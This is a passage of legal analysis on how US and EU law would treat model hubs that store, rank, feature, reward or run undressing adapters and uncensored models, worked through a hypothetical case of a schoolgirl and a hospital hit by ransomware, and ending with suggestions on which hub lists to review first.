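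The girl's lawyers could try *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), in which a headlamp bought through Amazon had started a fire. The Fourth Circuit refused to apply Section 230 because the claim concerned the lamp and not the words on its product page. An adapter is also more like an appliance than an article, because the harm comes from what it does and not from reading its numbers. The hub would reply that the lamp was a physical object, while the adapter consists entirely of what the uploader posted, so any complaint about it is a complaint about posted content. That reply should succeed for a hub that only stores and lists the file.

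Hosted inference is different because the hub's own computers make the picture the girl is complaining about. The boy supplied a photograph and an instruction, the uploader supplied the adapter, and another company trained the base model, but none of them supplied the finished picture. If the hub is even partly responsible for creating the picture, Section 230 doesn't apply.

Courts have protected software that reworks what others provide. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), Google's software turned false addresses published by scam locksmiths into map pins, which presented the same false information in another form. The undressing adapter, by contrast, adds a naked body that wasn't in the photograph. That body makes the picture unlawful, so the adapter closely fits the *Roommates.com* test. At the hearing in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that when AI writes a poem or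 a polemic, it goes beyond selecting and analysing other people's material and may not be protected.

The hub would answer that its processors, like a photocopier, do whatever the user and the uploader tell them. This argument is decent for a free Space on Hugging Face, where the author writes the code and the hub provides a machine. It is much weaker for Civitai's generator, because Civitai chooses which models to load and charges for the pictures. None of the appeals rulings above concerns generated output, so both hubs would be taking a risk.

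### What the girl could still claim

A hub that loses its Section 230 protection can still win the case. Roommates.com won four years after a court denied it that protection, because the same court decided that housing discrimination laws did not apply to choosing a roommate. The girl therefore also needs a valid legal claim against the hub.

**Aiding and abetting.** The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Gonzalez*. The family of a man who died in a 2017 Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law. The companies knew the group used their sites, and their algorithms recommended its posts. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. Their algorithms had matched Islamic State's posts with interested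 users in the same way as any other content.

*Taamneh* was about a terrorism statute, but the Court drew on the general law of aiding and abetting, so state courts are likely to find it persuasive. A hub whose formula put the adapter in Trending would have a strong defence. General knowledge that the site contains undressing tools, such as Hugging Face had after the audit and Senator Hassan's letter, would not be enough by itself to make the hub liable. The defence weakens if staff knew about the particular adapter and then gave it extra help, by featuring it or letting a commission for it go ahead. The justices also left room for liability when somebody supplies unusually dangerous goods. A lawyer could argue that a file whose main use is making fake nudes fits that description, unlike Twitter.

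**Negligence.** The hub can argue that it owed the girl no duty of care. The Ninth Circuit accepted that argument in *Dyroff*, and as Goldman notes in *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit*, it did so on much the same ground as the Section 230 defence, that the site's features worked identically in every group. The hub can also argue that the boy's decision broke the chain of causation, as the shooter's did in Buffalo. But Judge Halligan stressed that the shooter's attack was carefully planned and extreme. A court could easily find the boy's act foreseeable, because he needs only a minute and a photograph, and he uses the adapter for the one purpose its page advertises.

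It would be harder to prove that the ranking made a difference. American courts normally require a plaintiff to show that it more likely than not did. On the invented figures from earlier, the chance that it did is 26% for a user who came through the default list, because most such users would have found a similar adapter nearby. If the plaintiff instead challenges the hub's failure to demote every undressing adapter, the chance on the same figures is 64% (4,500 ÷ 7,000). She should therefore sue over the policy rather than the position of one file, though a claim about policy looks even more like a claim about editing.

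**Product liability.** Sellers can be liable for defective products even if they took care, and plaintiffs increasingly describe websites as products. A Los Angeles jury found this year that Meta and Google had harmed a young woman's mental health. Meta has asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The Fourth Circuit rejected the product claim in *M.P.* for a similar reason, since nobody could show that Facebook's algorithm was dangerous without pointing to the posts it favoured.

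A claim about Trending would meet the same objection, but a claim about a picture generator might not. In May 2025 a Florida federal judge allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a law, the AI LEAD Act, that would classify AI systems as products for such lawsuits. Amazon ultimately won the headlamp case because it hadn't sold the lamp, however, so even if the generator counted as a product, the girl would have to persuade the court that the hub, and not just the uploader, had supplied it.

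### Copyright after *Cox*

Section 230 has no effect on intellectual property law, so a film studio can sue a hub over an adapter that draws its characters. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court made such suits much harder. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who pirated music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. A monitoring company had sent Cox more than 160,000 infringement notices, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

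The Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways, by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that it offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve users it knows are infringing is no longer enough to make a provider liable. The hub in the Ultraman case lost because it should have known what its users were uploading, and an American court could not now hold a hub liable for contributing on that basis.

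Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the new rule. *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), by AIPLA, an intellectual property lawyers' association that had argued for a broader rule, reports that she would have kept other forms of secondary liability. But seven justices joined the majority opinion, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), so hubs can rely on it.

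A general hub is not tailored to infringement. An adapter that can draw only one studio's character might be, but the uploader made it. A hub's curation matters most as evidence of inducement. Putting such an adapter on a page headed with the character's name, under an invitation to make your own pictures of him, comes close to inducement. A hub also remains exposed to vicarious liability, under which a company is liable if it profits directly from infringement that it could have stopped. If the hub runs the adapter, it may also face claims that it copied the work itself, though American courts usually treat the person who starts the copying as the copier, which helps hubs against those claims.

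Women whose faces appear in celebrity adapters have a related claim. Many states give people a right of publicity, which lets them control the commercial use of their likeness. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property claims. The Third Circuit applies it to the right of publicity, but the Ninth Circuit limits it to federal intellectual property law. An actress whose name a hub uses to sell a homepage slot would therefore have a better chance of winning in the Third Circuit.

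### Federal crimes and the 48-hour rule

Section 230 is also no defence to a federal prosecution. If staff know that an adapter's sample pictures show a child being abused and leave them up, prosecutors can charge them and the company. The undressing adapter itself is harder to prosecute, because it contains no such picture. To convict the hub of aiding the boy's crime, the government would have to prove that somebody there meant to help him commit it. Courts have mostly refused to let victims use the criminal exception in their own lawsuits, so it usually applies only if a prosecutor brings charges.

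The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The boy commits this crime if he sends the picture around the school to humiliate her. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement, and victims can't sue under it. Civitai clearly has to comply because it hosts public image galleries. Hugging Face probably does too, since users supply nearly everything on its site.

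The duty applies to an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person. That sounds like a picture rather than a model, but the definition borrows from the federal child pornography laws, where a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". Congress was presumably thinking of ordinary image files, but a woman whose former boyfriend has trained an adapter on her nude photographs could argue that the file contains data that converts into pictures of her. This argument strains the definition, though less so if the adapter reproduces a training photograph almost exactly.

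The argument fails for the undressing adapter because the girl can't identify the adapter as a depiction of herself. If the boy posted the picture on Civitai, the site must remove it within 48 hours, but the adapter can stay. If a Space sent the picture to his browser without keeping a copy, the hub has nothing to remove. The rule about identical copies doesn't help much either, because the adapter makes a new picture every time.

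Her request could still change the hub's position in a lawsuit. Pictures posted on Civitai often come with a list of the models used to make them, so a moderator handling her complaint may see the adapter's name on the same page. The hub would then know about a specific file and a specific victim, the sort of knowledge the platforms in *Taamneh* lacked.

### The undressing adapter, act by act

The table gives a forecast of whether Section 230 would protect a hub against the girl's claim for each of the eight acts.

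| Act | In most federal courts | In the Third Circuit, after *Anderson* |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Yes | Yes |
| Indexing for search | Yes | Probably |
| Tagging | Yes, unless the hub itself writes a category for undressing | The same |
| Ranking by popularity | Yes | Doubtful, because the court left open formulas that follow only users' behaviour |
| Featuring | Probably, except for what staff write about the model | Probably not |
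| Selling placement | Probably | Doubtful, since the bidder picks the model but the hub presents it as featured |
| Rewarding creation | Doubtful once staff approve the request | The same |
| Running the model | Doubtful for a free Space, and probably not for a generator that the hub stocks itself | The same |

A hub in the Third Circuit risks liability as soon as it ranks the adapter. Elsewhere in the US, the risk becomes serious once the hub rewards someone for making the adapter.

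Most courts would protect a hub that features a model, because they have protected editors who chose what to publish by hand. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the operator of a gossip site picked which users' submissions to post and added his own comments. The Sixth Circuit held that he had not developed the submissions by selecting them, or even by seeming to endorse them. Under that ruling, the girl can't sue over a staff member's decision to put the undressing adapter on a weekly list, even if the staff member knew what it does. That result is harsh, since the decision is blameworthy, but Section 230 protection depends little on blame. Paid placement doesn't add to the hub's legal risk, since the Fourth Circuit gave no weight to Facebook's profit motive.

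Rewards are riskier because the hub may help create the unlawful material. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website sold people's private phone records, which it paid outside researchers to obtain. The Tenth Circuit held that the website had helped develop those records because it solicited and paid for material it knew to be confidential. If a hub only provides a blank form for bounties, its role is closer to that of Roommates.com in providing a comments box. If a moderator reads a request for an adapter that undresses women, approves it and lets the site release the payment, the hub looks more like Accusearch.

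The girl may have another way around Section 230, through the payments. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let Santa Monica hold Airbnb liable for handling bookings of unlicensed holiday homes, because the city's rule regulated the transactions and not the content of the listings. If a state made it unlawful to arrange paid work on undressing tools, Civitai would have trouble arguing that it was only publishing, because it handles the payments for commissions.

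### An uncensored model and a hospital

If a criminal used an abliterated GLM-5.3 to write ransomware and lock a hospital's computers, and the hospital sued the hub, the Section 230 answers for storing, indexing and ranking would hardly change. Rewards would become safer for the hub, because removing a model's refusals isn't unlawful in itself and a bounty for doing so adds nothing illegal. That reasoning wouldn't cover a bounty for ransomware. Outside the Third Circuit, then, Section 230 protection first becomes doubtful when the hub runs the model, because the output is new text that neither the user nor the uploader wrote.

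The hospital would also have a harder case than the girl once the liability shield was gone. Many people use such models lawfully, so it would be hard to argue that the hub was supplying dangerous goods in the sense of *Taamneh*. A ransomware attack takes planning, and a judge could follow the New York court and find that the criminal's choices broke the chain of causation. The attacker is also better able than a schoolboy to find another model if the hub hides this one. Prosecutors would need proof that somebody at the hub meant to help with the attack. They might find it if staff had featured the model with a line praising its ransomware, but they would be unlikely to find it in a trending score.

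The available evidence may decide most of these cases before a court reaches the legal questions. If the criminal downloaded the model, investigators may never learn that it wrote the code. If he used the hub's hosted version, the hub may have logged his account, his requests and the code it sent back. Those records would help the hospital prove that this model wrote the ransomware, and would also show a jury what the hub could have noticed while he was asking for it.

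## Judging the case under EU law

If the girl lives in Lyon or Munich, French or German law decides whether a hub owes her compensation, because the EU has no single law on who must pay for this kind of harm. But the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation for online services used in the EU, gives hosts a single EU-wide defence, a safe harbour that a hub can invoke whenever someone tries to hold it liable for a user's upload. The DSA protects hubs less than Section 230 does, because a host that learns of illegal content has to act on it.

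### The safe harbour and how a host loses it

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a host isn't liable for what a user asked it to store as long as it doesn't know that the content is illegal. Once it knows, it must remove the content or block access "expeditiously", though the Act doesn't set a specific deadline.

Prosecutors have to show that the host actually knew of the illegality, but someone claiming damages, like the girl, can instead show that the host was aware of facts that made it apparent. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a host meets this second test if a diligent business in its position would have recognised the illegality, whether from its own investigations or from a report.

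That is close to the constructive knowledge over which Shuimu lost the Ultraman case, but in Europe the awareness has to concern a particular item. Under Recital 22 of the DSA, a host doesn't lose protection just because it knows in general that people also use its service to store illegal material. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and judges use them to interpret its articles.) The list of links that Transformer sent Hugging Face in 2025 therefore threatened the company's protection more than the 2026 audit's percentages did.

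A host can also fall outside the safe harbour without knowing about a particular file. Article 6 doesn't cover uploads by users who act under the host's authority or control. Under Recital 18, the safe harbour also doesn't cover a host that plays an "active role" giving it knowledge of, or control over, the content.

A court can order even a host that keeps its protection to stop or prevent an infringement. If the girl can find the adapter, she could therefore ask a judge to order its removal without proving that the hub was at fault.

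### Whether promotion is an active role

The cosmetics company L'Oréal sued eBay because people were selling counterfeits and unboxed testers of its products there. eBay had helped some sellers improve and promote their offers, and had bought Google advertisements that led shoppers to listings. The Court of Justice held that eBay would not lose its protection from liability merely by storing the offers, setting the terms of sale and charging for the service. It would lose that protection for offers it had helped to promote or whose presentation it had helped to optimise. The Court left the English court to decide what eBay had done.

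Read alone, that ruling threatens every ranked list, because a list promotes whatever is at the top. But in 2021 the same court decided *YouTube and Cyando*, which joined two German cases. The music producer Frank Peterson had sued YouTube over Sarah Brightman recordings on the site, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran the file-hosting service Uploaded. The judges held that YouTube did not gain specific knowledge of illegal videos by automatically indexing uploads, offering a search box, or recommending videos to users based on their profiles or preferences. EU legislators copied this into Recital 22 almost word for word.

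The two rulings are consistent if *L'Oréal* concerns help with particular offers and *YouTube* concerns software that treats every upload alike. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the advocate general who advised the judges in *YouTube*, suggested that a host controls content when it selects the content, takes part in its substance in some other way, or presents it as the host's own. A hub does none of these things when its Trending list ranks the undressing adapter by likes. But staff who put the adapter on a weekly list have selected it, and they have presumably read its page.

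Hugging Face seems to show everyone the same list, unlike YouTube, which personalises its recommendations. This should help the company, since a count of likes tells its staff even less about a model than a user's profile would. Under Recital 22, automatic recommendation is "not a sufficient ground" for finding specific knowledge, but a claimant can still combine it with other evidence. If an employee checks the top 20 every morning, for example, the girl's lawyers could ask what that employee saw on the day the adapter was on the list.

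Selling a prominent position doesn't by itself end the safe harbour. In *Google France* (2010), a case about advertisements shown when people searched for brand names, the Court of Justice held that Google did not lose the safe harbour merely because advertisers paid and Google set the payment terms. Google's role in writing an advertisement or choosing its keywords could matter. By this reasoning, Civitai can auction homepage positions and keep the safe harbour while software handles the bids. Its claim to the safe harbour weakens once someone opens the adapter's page to check that it is suitable for a general audience.

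Rewarding uploaders is riskier for a platform. Cyando paid uploaders according to how often others downloaded their files. The Court of Justice held that a platform can itself infringe copyright if it knowingly promotes illegal sharing, and that a business model that encourages such sharing can be evidence of this. Civitai's payments to model makers resemble Cyando's, although Civitai can point out that most of them reward lawful work.

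Copyright owners can also turn to the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Under it, a service can be directly liable if one of its main purposes is to give the public access to large amounts of protected work that users upload and that the service "organises and promotes" for profit. The directive exempts platforms for developing and sharing open-source software, which may help Hugging Face more than Civitai, which has image galleries.

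### Checking models voluntarily

Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose the safe harbour solely because it searches for illegal content on its own initiative, provided that it does so diligently and in good faith. Hubs therefore have less reason to fear that looking for bad models would make them active hosts.

Under Article 7, a claimant can still rely on what the hub's checks reveal, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff check 10,000 models a year as they enter the first pages of Trending, and that 25 of these undress people. Staff remove 22 and wrongly approve three. Article 7 stops a claimant from arguing that the checks gave the hub an active role towards all 10,000. But she can still argue that an employee opened the pages of the three approved models and that their titles made the purpose obvious. A hub that never checked wouldn't face this argument until somebody reported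 a model, so the law still gives hubs some incentive not to check.

The Digital Services Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store (Article 8), so no authority can order Hugging Face to inspect all 3 million models for illegality.

### Personal data and the *Russmedia* ruling

On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice created a large exception to these protections in *Russmedia*. Someone had posted an advertisement on the Romanian marketplace publi24.ro that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it.

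The judges held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the woman's data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Russmedia had set the conditions for publishing advertisements, and its terms allowed it to reuse or delete them for its own purposes. Before publication, a marketplace like Russmedia's has to identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, a legal category that includes information about a person's sex life. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. The hosting safe harbour did not exempt Russmedia from these duties, even though the company had acted quickly.

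The ruling is about marketplaces, and courts have yet to decide how far it extends to model hubs. An adapter of an actress's face is the easiest case for extending it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, gave a similar example of a model that plainly isn't anonymous, one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate them. If the adapter contains the actress's personal data and its page advertises pornography of her, a hub would struggle to distinguish itself from Russmedia. Hugging Face's terms also let it remove content at its sole discretion, and a similar right counted against Russmedia.

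The undressing adapter contains no data about the girl, so the ruling gives her no claim over its page or its ranking. But if the boy uses it in a Space, her photograph passes through the hub's computers. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but that exemption covers the boy, not a company that supplies him with the means. The hub would reply that it was only processing the photograph for the Space's author, who would then be mainly responsible. That argument is weaker for Civitai, because it chose to load the models that its generator runs. For a girl whose picture was made by such a generator, a privacy claim may be the best one against the hub, because it avoids Article 6.

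### Whether a model file can be illegal content

Article 6 matters only if the hub is storing something illegal. The fake nude is illegal, at least when the boy spreads it. As Bouchaud and Semenzin explain, a 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize producing manipulated sexual material of a person and then making it available to the public. The adapter is harder to classify. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wrote in April that the DSA mainly addresses the spread of manipulated sexual content on platforms.

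The DSA's definition is broader than that comment suggests. "Illegal content" is any information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity", including the sale of products. A file of weights and the page that advertises it are both information. The definition also covers text about illegal services. The audit found user-written articles on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and how well they preserved the victim's face. Those articles contain no nude pictures but may be illegal if they promote a service that the law bans.

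An adapter can therefore be illegal content if some other law makes supplying it illegal. National criminal law may do so for an adapter built to produce child abuse images. For an uncensored language model, the nearest rule is in a 2013 directive on attacks against computer systems. It requires member states to punish people who intentionally distribute programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, if they mean others to use them that way. A model might qualify if its maker promotes it by describing the ransomware it wrote. Most abliterated models would not, because answering every question doesn't make a model primarily an attack tool.

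Until December 2026 no EU law clearly made it illegal to supply a tool for undressing adults.

### The ban on nudification systems

That changed with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. They became law on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

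The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if making such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

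The second situation covers far more than tools advertised for undressing people. An ordinary image editor that undresses people on a plain request without any checks, like most of the leading ones in the July audit, would seem to break the ban even if its author never considered nudity. According to the European Union's recitals, suitable safeguards could include prompt filters, output checks and a way to report misuse. A system intended to make intimate pictures of real people needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

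#### A model is not yet a system

The ban applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model isn't a system on its own. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains, in its account of Recital 97, that a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. An undressing Space has an interface and is clearly a system. The adapter has no interface, so its uploader can argue that he has supplied only part of a system.

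This supports about half of the complaint by Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, that Europe is banning the apps while the tools remain upstream on a hub. The ban covers Spaces, which are upstream apps. A file that people download and run at home probably falls outside it, although a regulator could argue that an adapter is only useful inside a system whose purpose is illegal. An open-source licence doesn't help the uploader, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes systems that fall under its bans.

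#### Whether the hub is a provider, distributor or deployer

The ban on putting systems on the market applies to providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name. The provider of an undressing Space is normally its author. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission gives examples in which the person who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider. By analogy, Hugging Face doesn't become the provider of a Space just by hosting it.

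A model hub looks more like a distributor, the AI Act's term for a business in the supply chain that makes somebody else's system available. The Act's ban covers "placing on the market" (making a system available in the EU for the first time), "putting into service" and "use", but doesn't mention distributors. The Act does give distributors duties, but mainly for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring.

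The uploader may also escape responsibility, because supplying a system counts only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". A student who publishes a free Space as a hobby could say he isn't in business. Because Hugging Face is a business, a regulator might argue that it was the first to offer the Space commercially, but the regulator would still have to explain how somebody else's program became a system under Hugging Face's name.

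A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional reasons. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as also reaching users who create fake nudes of real people, but because of that exception it probably doesn't cover the boy, so national criminal law would have to deal with him. A hub that runs a Space is arguably a deployer, but deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, and Hugging Face can truthfully say that this isn't its purpose.

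Civitai is probably the provider of its generator, because it combines models with an interface, offers the result under its own name and charges for it. If the generator lets users in the EU undress identifiable people, Civitai needs adequate safeguards, regardless of who made the adapter. Its rule against images of real people would count as one safeguard only if its software or staff reliably enforce it.

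#### What the ban changes for a hub that only hosts

The AI Act expressly preserves the DSA's safe harbours, so a hub that unknowingly hosts an undressing Space is no more liable today than it was in November. Its position changes when somebody reports the Space. The hub could previously ask which law a tool for undressing adults broke, and the answer depended on the country. Now that there is a clear EU ban, the hub will find it much harder to say that the illegality wasn't apparent.

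Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Seven percent of Hugging Face's estimated $150 million revenue is $10.5 million, so the €35 million limit would apply. If Nvidia completes its purchase and regulators count Nvidia's turnover, which was about $216 billion in its last financial year, the maximum would be about $15 billion, more than Nvidia agreed to pay for the hub. Regulators are unlikely to impose a fine that large, but the possibility gives Nvidia a legal reason to pay attention to Spaces.

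Enforcement will probably be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version could settle whether an adapter counts as a system and what duties a hub has as a distributor.

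### Duties that come with hosting and ranking

Several DSA duties apply whether or not a hub is liable for any model.

**Notices.** Under Article 16, every host must let anyone report illegal content electronically. It must decide on each report promptly and tell the person who made the report what it decided. On its public moderation page, Hugging Face does not promise to review reported repositories, but in the EU it must. A host is treated as knowing about a reported item if a diligent host could see that it is illegal without detailed legal analysis.

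A proper report has to give the exact location of the content, such as its web address. The girl can rarely do that, but journalists and researchers can file reports for her, since Article 16 isn't limited to victims. Reports normally need the sender's name and email address, except when they concern child sexual abuse.

**Demotion.** Article 17 requires a host to give an uploader reasons when it restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the host's rules. Demoting an item or hiding it from search counts as a restriction. Hugging Face can therefore lawfully "unrank" a model in the EU, but generally not in secret. If the company pushes an uncensored model off the Trending list under its content policy, it has to give the uploader its reasons and explain how to appeal.

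Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to "recommender systems", which include any automated method a platform uses to order what visitors see, such as search results or a trending list. The platform's terms must set out the main ranking criteria, why some count more than others, and any options users have to change them. The company may keep its exact formula private, but an employee's remark elsewhere that the trending list reflects the past week's likes does not satisfy the duty to explain the ranking in the terms. Article 27 requires only this explanation, so a hub complies even if the criteria it truthfully explains put undressing tools first.

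Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to label advertisements and name the person on whose behalf each one is shown and, if different, whoever paid for it. The Act defines an advertisement as information that a platform displays to promote someone's message in return for payment. A model featured through Civitai's auction seems to fit that definition, in which case the heading "Featured Models" alone would not meet the requirement.

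Articles 26 and 27 don't apply to small companies, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. A young hub could be exempt even if it drives millions of downloads of the models it features. Articles 16 and 17 apply to hosts of any size.

#### Very large platforms

The DSA's strongest rules on ranking apply only to platforms that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess every year how their design, including their ranking systems, contributes to risks such as illegal content, violence against women and harm to children. They must then reduce those risks, for instance by changing the ranking, and pay for independent audits. If Hugging Face were designated, the audit's findings about its default order for image-editing Spaces would be hard to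 leave out of its assessment.

No model hub appears to be on the EU's list of very large platforms and search engines. *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés* (Lellouche, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. Apple's and Google's app stores, which also rank software written by outsiders, were among the first services designated in 2023. Hugging Face's 18 million users worldwide aren't directly comparable with the legal count, which includes people who browse without an account, but the company would need far more European visitors than that figure suggests to be designated.

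Nvidia's purchase wouldn't change this, because the threshold depends on how many users the service has, not on the size of its owner. The distinction also affects who enforces the nudification ban. The European Union gave the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise AI systems that are part of a very large platform, while national authorities will normally deal with a Space on Hugging Face.

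### The new Product Liability Directive

Member states must apply a new directive on defective products to anything that enters the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes psychological harm if doctors recognise it as a medical condition, so a diagnosis of depression could support a claim, but humiliation alone could not.

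The adapter works as its maker intended, but a product can also be defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. A system that breaks the nudification ban arguably lacks that safety. The girl can sue even though she never used the product, because the directive protects anyone injured by a defective product.

An online platform can be liable in place of a missing manufacturer if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the platform, or someone under its control, supplies it. The injured person must also be unable to identify a responsible business in the EU. Once they ask, the platform has a month to name such a business or its own supplier of the product. If it can't, it is liable.

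This is one of the few rules in EU law under which the look of a featured list could decide who is liable. But few adapters will meet its conditions, because most uploaders are hobbyists rather than traders, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A "Featured Models" heading above a stranger's username also probably doesn't suggest that the hub made the models. Civitai's paid commissions come closer to meeting the conditions. Civitai could also be liable as the manufacturer of its own generator, whether or not it looks like the supplier.

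The directive is no use to the hospital attacked with ransomware, because only natural persons can claim under it.

### The French referral

Loupia reported that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the audit's findings to three bodies. Their powers differ, and the European Commission can do the least about Hugging Face under the DSA, since its direct supervision covers very large platforms.

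Arcom, the French media regulator, coordinates enforcement of the DSA in France. It would be the main supervisor if Hugging Face's principal EU establishment is its Paris office. It could check whether the company's reporting system works, whether staff act on reports, and whether the terms explain the ranking. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or $9 million on the estimated revenue. Arcom could not fine Hugging Face under Article 27 merely because a tool that undresses people ranked first. Pharos, the police service that deals with illegal content, could follow up the sexual requests that targeted minors, but the researchers deliberately kept no information identifying the people who made those requests.

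No formal proceedings against Hugging Face appear to have followed the audit by early December. One reason may be that Bouchaud and Semenzin expressly drew no legal conclusions and left the authorities to identify which rules, if any, the company had broken. Timing also mattered, because at the end of July the nudification ban was law but did not yet apply, so the authorities had to rely on the DSA and on criminal laws about images. If the same Spaces are still online without safeguards, the authorities can now enforce a specific ban against their creators, and a report to Hugging Face that links to the Spaces would put its safe harbour at risk.

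### The undressing adapter under each act

The forecast below assumes that the girl sues for damages and that nobody has yet reported the adapter.

| Act | Does the hub keep the safe harbour? | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Yes | The hub must accept and answer reports |
| Indexing for search | Yes, under Recital 22 | The terms must explain how search orders results |
| Tagging | Yes if the uploader tags; probably not if staff read the page, add a label and leave it up | If staff hide the adapter from search, they must tell the uploader why |
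| Ranking by popularity | Yes, unless she can prove that staff noticed it | The terms must explain the ranking; the hub must give reasons for a demotion |
| Featuring | Probably not, if staff chose the adapter | A misleading presentation could support a product claim |
| Selling placement | Probably, while only software handles the bids | The hub must label the placement as an advertisement |
| Rewarding creation | Doubtful once staff have read and approved the request | Paid commissions could support a product claim |
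| Running the model | Doubtful for a free Space; probably not for a generator that the hub stocks | Privacy law, the nudification ban and product liability |

Small hubs escape the duties to explain the ranking and label advertisements.

Europe and the US differ most in how they treat featuring. Most American courts would protect a hub whose staff knowingly picked the undressing adapter. A European court would ask what those staff knew, and they would struggle to show that they had chosen the adapter without learning what it does. The hub could still argue that a file for use at home isn't an AI system and that supplying it was lawful. That defence is stronger for an adapter than for a Space, and weaker where national law prohibits such tools.

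It is doubtful that Article 6 protects a hub when it runs a model, because the article covers the storage of information that a user provides, and no user provided the finished picture. As under Section 230, this problem counts against Civitai's generator more than against a free Space.

The answer for the acts at the top of the table changes once the hub receives a valid report. If the adapter gets 1,000 downloads a day and the hub removes it the next day, the safe harbour should still cover the downloads before the report, and probably those on the day staff spent checking. If the hub takes a month, the adapter is downloaded roughly 30,000 times after staff learned of it, and she can claim against the hub if one of those downloads was her classmate's. She would have to prove when he downloaded it. The hub's logs may show that, and a court in most member states could order the hub to produce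 them.

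## Setting tags, rankings and featured lists responsibly

American law often lets a hub leave an undressing adapter up. EU law usually lets it wait for a valid report before acting, and someone like the girl in the worked case can seldom send one. A hub that doesn't want to promote such tools has to look for them itself, and with 3 million models it has to decide where to look first.

### Choosing the lists to review

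It makes sense to start with lists that show people models they weren't looking for. Staff picks and paid positions are the easiest to review because there are few of them and the hub chose or sold each one. If Civitai still adds 200 auctioned checkpoints to its generator each week, checking each one for ten minutes would take about 33 hours a week, less than one full-time job.

Checking the first ten pages of Hugging Face's default Trending list might take five hours a day, but it could easily have missed the Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested. Those came first in the image-editing category, though not necessarily on the whole site. A hub should therefore also review the first pages of any category where one tool can hurt a particular person, such as image editing or voice cloning.

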